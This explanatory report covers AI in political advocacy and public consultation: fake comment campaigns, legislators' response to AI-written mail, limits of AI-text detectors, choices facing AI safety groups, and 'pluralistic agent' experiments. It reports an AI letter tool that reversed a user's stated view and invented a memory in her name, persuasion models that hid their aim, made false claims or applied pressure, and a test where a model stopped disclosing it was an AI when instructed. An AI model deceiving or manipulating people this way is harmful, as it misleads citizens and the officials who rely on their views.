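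Repetition exposed the fakes in both cases. A language model could now write a different comment each time, which would defeat the test that worked in 2017. Different wording would not hide the internet addresses and timing that exposed the vaping responses, but a careful sender could vary those too. Maani told *The Guardian* that future campaigns may be harder to catch. The cases that become public are probably the clumsier ones, so they are a poor guide to how common the practice is.

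Some consultations collect too little information to detect even a crude campaign of fake responses. An Irish consultation on vaping, which closed in January 2024, received 15,821 responses but collected no identifying information. According to The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024), the department could not identify any response as fraudulent and took people's word that they lived in Ireland.

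### A letter that argued the opposite

In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to warn that the film studio Paramount might leave the state. The group blamed a lawsuit by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, and offered on its website to help people write to him. Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposed the merger, typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for trying to block it.

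The site's AI then emailed her a draft letter in her name. As she recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* (2026), the letter urged Bonta to drop his opposition to the merger and included an invented memory of struggling to find work. It would have gone out only if she had pressed "Send."

Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and founded the company that supplied the AI, told Antell that she had "uncovered something that should not have happened." He said the group had since strengthened its safeguards, and pointed out that she had knowingly entered an opposing view to test the system. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (2026), Antell reports that the group then appeared to have taken the tool down. It is unclear whether the tool reversed anyone else's message. Kelly said the campaign was independent of Paramount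 but would not say who paid for it.

Antell compares the case with 2017, when nearly 18 million net-neutrality comments were fake. Those campaigns faked the commenters, whereas this one recruited real people and made up their reasons. Checking identities would not have caught it, because her name, email address and ZIP code were genuine.

A campaign can also mislead officials by sending only the messages it agrees with, even if it doesn't change anyone's words. A resident of Knoxville, Tennessee, said an earlier site linked to the same group sent messages to the county commission only for people who supported surveillance cameras. Suppose 1,000 people visit such a site about an AI testing bill, and 300 of them oppose the bill, as the site's owner does. The legislature would receive 300 sincere letters against the bill and none for it, although the other 700 visitors did not oppose it.

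### Whether legislators can tell

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators treat AI-written mail differently from mail written by people. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, on these letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

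Response rates to the AI-written emails were only 2% lower overall than to the human-written ones. They were about 4% lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and showed no clear difference on gun control, health or education. A few mistakes revealed that a model had written the emails, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" describing herself as a single father.

A reply suggests that an office took the sender for a real constituent, but it doesn't show that the letter influenced a vote. If offices send almost everyone a standard letter, the difference in reply rates would be small even if staff had doubts about the sender. There does not seem to be a newer experiment of this kind. Today's models make fewer mistakes like naming a single father Rebecca, but legislative staff also have more reason to suspect AI than they did in 2020. Mail about AI policy might make them especially suspicious.

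### How officials can respond

Officials can pay more attention to what comments contain than to how many there are. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Marcum and Paine, who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out that American law focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments about a proposed rule and does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. A million copies of one comment should then count for little more than a single copy.

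This approach protects agencies well against copied text but less well against language models, which can produce thousands of comments that each make a slightly different argument. Staff would have to read them to find out whether any mattered. They already have more to read, since comments on the main federal website rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. The growth began long before language models and comes mostly from a few proposals that attract huge numbers of comments. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies agency procedures, asked for information on how agencies process comments.

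Large numbers of comments can still matter politically because they attract press coverage. Marcum and Paine note that, until recently, people could raise the website's public count of submitted comments to any number they liked. Legislators have more reason than agencies to care about numbers, since they want to know how many voters share a view.

Maani and Gilmore recommend screening more strictly for bots and asking about conflicts of interest. But Azzurra Moores of the British think tank Demos told *The Guardian* that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

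Software that detects AI-written text is a poor filter. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy of close to 90%. If AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 letters a legislator receives, a detector that is right 90% of the time about both kinds would flag 180 of the AI letters and 80 of the 800 human ones, so 31% of the flagged letters would be by humans. Even the other 69% may express real opinions, because a constituent who asks a chatbot to improve her letter still holds the view in it. The detector would also miss the Knoxville problem, in which the selection is misleading even if the messages are sincere.

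The two researchers suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. Meetings at least show how many supporters will make an effort. Kelly told Antell that thousands of Californians had taken part in his campaign, but by her account only a handful of people came to its press conference.

### The choice facing AI safety groups

An AI safety group could use the same tools to campaign for a testing law or a pause. A chatbot would let a small staff reach thousands of people cheaply. The group might also worry that if only the industry's side sends AI-assisted letters, a legislator who counts letters will think the public opposes the law.

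This worry about opponents is a good reason to help real supporters write, but not to invent supporters or their reasons. If both sides flood a legislator with messages, she will stop trusting letters, and the side with more lobbyists will still be able to reach her. Sending many comments also does little to influence an agency that looks only for new arguments. AI would be more useful there for helping a small group analyze a long proposal and write one detailed comment.

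Accuracy is another problem. In the large British study of political attitudes, models told to persuade with facts made more false claims. In the petition study, using as many facts as possible produced the fewest signatures, so a group that wants signatures has less reason to do it. However, some of the more successful strategies put pressure on people, for example by having them imagine regretting not acting or by leading them from vague agreement to an explicit pledge, which comes closer to bypassing their reasoning.

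A campaign would probably lose little by avoiding such pressure. Supplying facts about the issue achieved about two-thirds of the effect of the combined strategy, and helping people plan when and how to act, which need not involve any pressure, achieved about nine-tenths. But the models in these experiments all concealed their goal of getting a signature. An honest campaign would reveal this, and the experiments do not show how many people would still sign.

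A group that misuses AI also risks a backlash if people find out. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment with 1,985 people, about three-quarters of whom read about campaigns' use of AI. Deceptive uses drew disapproval but did not measurably reduce support for the party involved. But political parties have loyal voters, who may forgive a deception rather than switch sides. An AI safety group depends more on its credibility, because much of its case rests on expert warnings that people can't check. If the group were caught inventing a constituent, opponents could use that as a reason to dismiss the warnings too.

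Even open use of AI may put some people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with had contacted them, through either a human campaigner or a chatbot. It warns that using AI for outreach has drawbacks. But an imagined chat is a limited test, and people in other experiments changed their minds despite knowing they were talking to an AI.

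A group that hires an outside company should also check the chatbot's instructions itself. Faisal reports a test by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time, but less than 5% of the time after the researchers told it never to disclose this. A group could test its own letter-writing tool as Antell tested Kelly's, by typing in the opposite view and reading the draft.

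Critics could also accuse a group of hypocrisy, as they do AI companies, if it warns about persuasive AI while using it. The group's position is consistent if it wants rules for persuasive AI and follows them itself, for instance by stating who runs its chatbot, what the chatbot is for and what instructions it has. A group that wants to ban AI persuasion would find its own use of it much harder to defend.

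No one seems to have published results from a chatbot built to explain catastrophic AI risk, so an advocacy group would be guessing how well one works. The existing evidence best supports using a chatbot openly to help people who already support a law sign a petition or write a letter in their own words. A group could measure the benefit by offering the chatbot to a random half of its mailing list and an ordinary link to the rest.

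### Using AI to gather opinion

AI can also help officials find out what people think. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* suggests that language models could summarize the opinions of thousands of people for a government and show how minority groups might respond to a decision. Such a summary could make a large consultation readable, but only as reliable as the responses. Even a perfect summary of the vaping consultation would have reported that most people opposed the restrictions.

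Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a more ambitious idea on AI policy itself. A "pluralistic agent" is an AI that interviews one person and then represents that person in a discussion with other people's agents. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 746 Americans help divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as bioweapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Each participant tried three methods:

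- joining a discussion with four AI agents
- having an agent take part in the discussion for them
- giving their views to a single AI, which then wrote the policy

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered sending an agent about as fair as taking part. But the other speakers represented simulated people, so the experiment does not show how participants would feel about losing an argument to a neighbor's agent.

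The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which all the people were simulated, to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If someone wants to divide the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

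Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Claude was the most influential of the five models. In a second set of discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, a group's budget was on average 6.2 points closer to the wishes of the people it represented than other groups' budgets were. Raising an agent's target length from 5 words per message to 100 added about 3.4 points, more than half the effect of being represented at all. A company or campaign that knew this could instruct its agents accordingly. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

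The design already includes some safeguards. The agents interview people separately before the discussion, so that nobody just follows the first speaker, and each agent sends one message per round. The researchers also suggest limiting how much each agent can say in total, but have not tested this. Exaggerating a person's preferences worked no better than stating them accurately, which removes one reason to cheat.

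Gathering opinions in this way can also change them. Participants' own preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 points after joining a discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of this may be ordinary variation, which the experiment couldn't separate out because no group answered twice without using any of the three methods. But whoever supplies the agents could influence the public while consulting it. Gemini ran all the agents that participants dealt with and wrote the final policy. A government using this method to set rules for AI companies could choose agents from several developers and have people check what their agents said before it counted the result.
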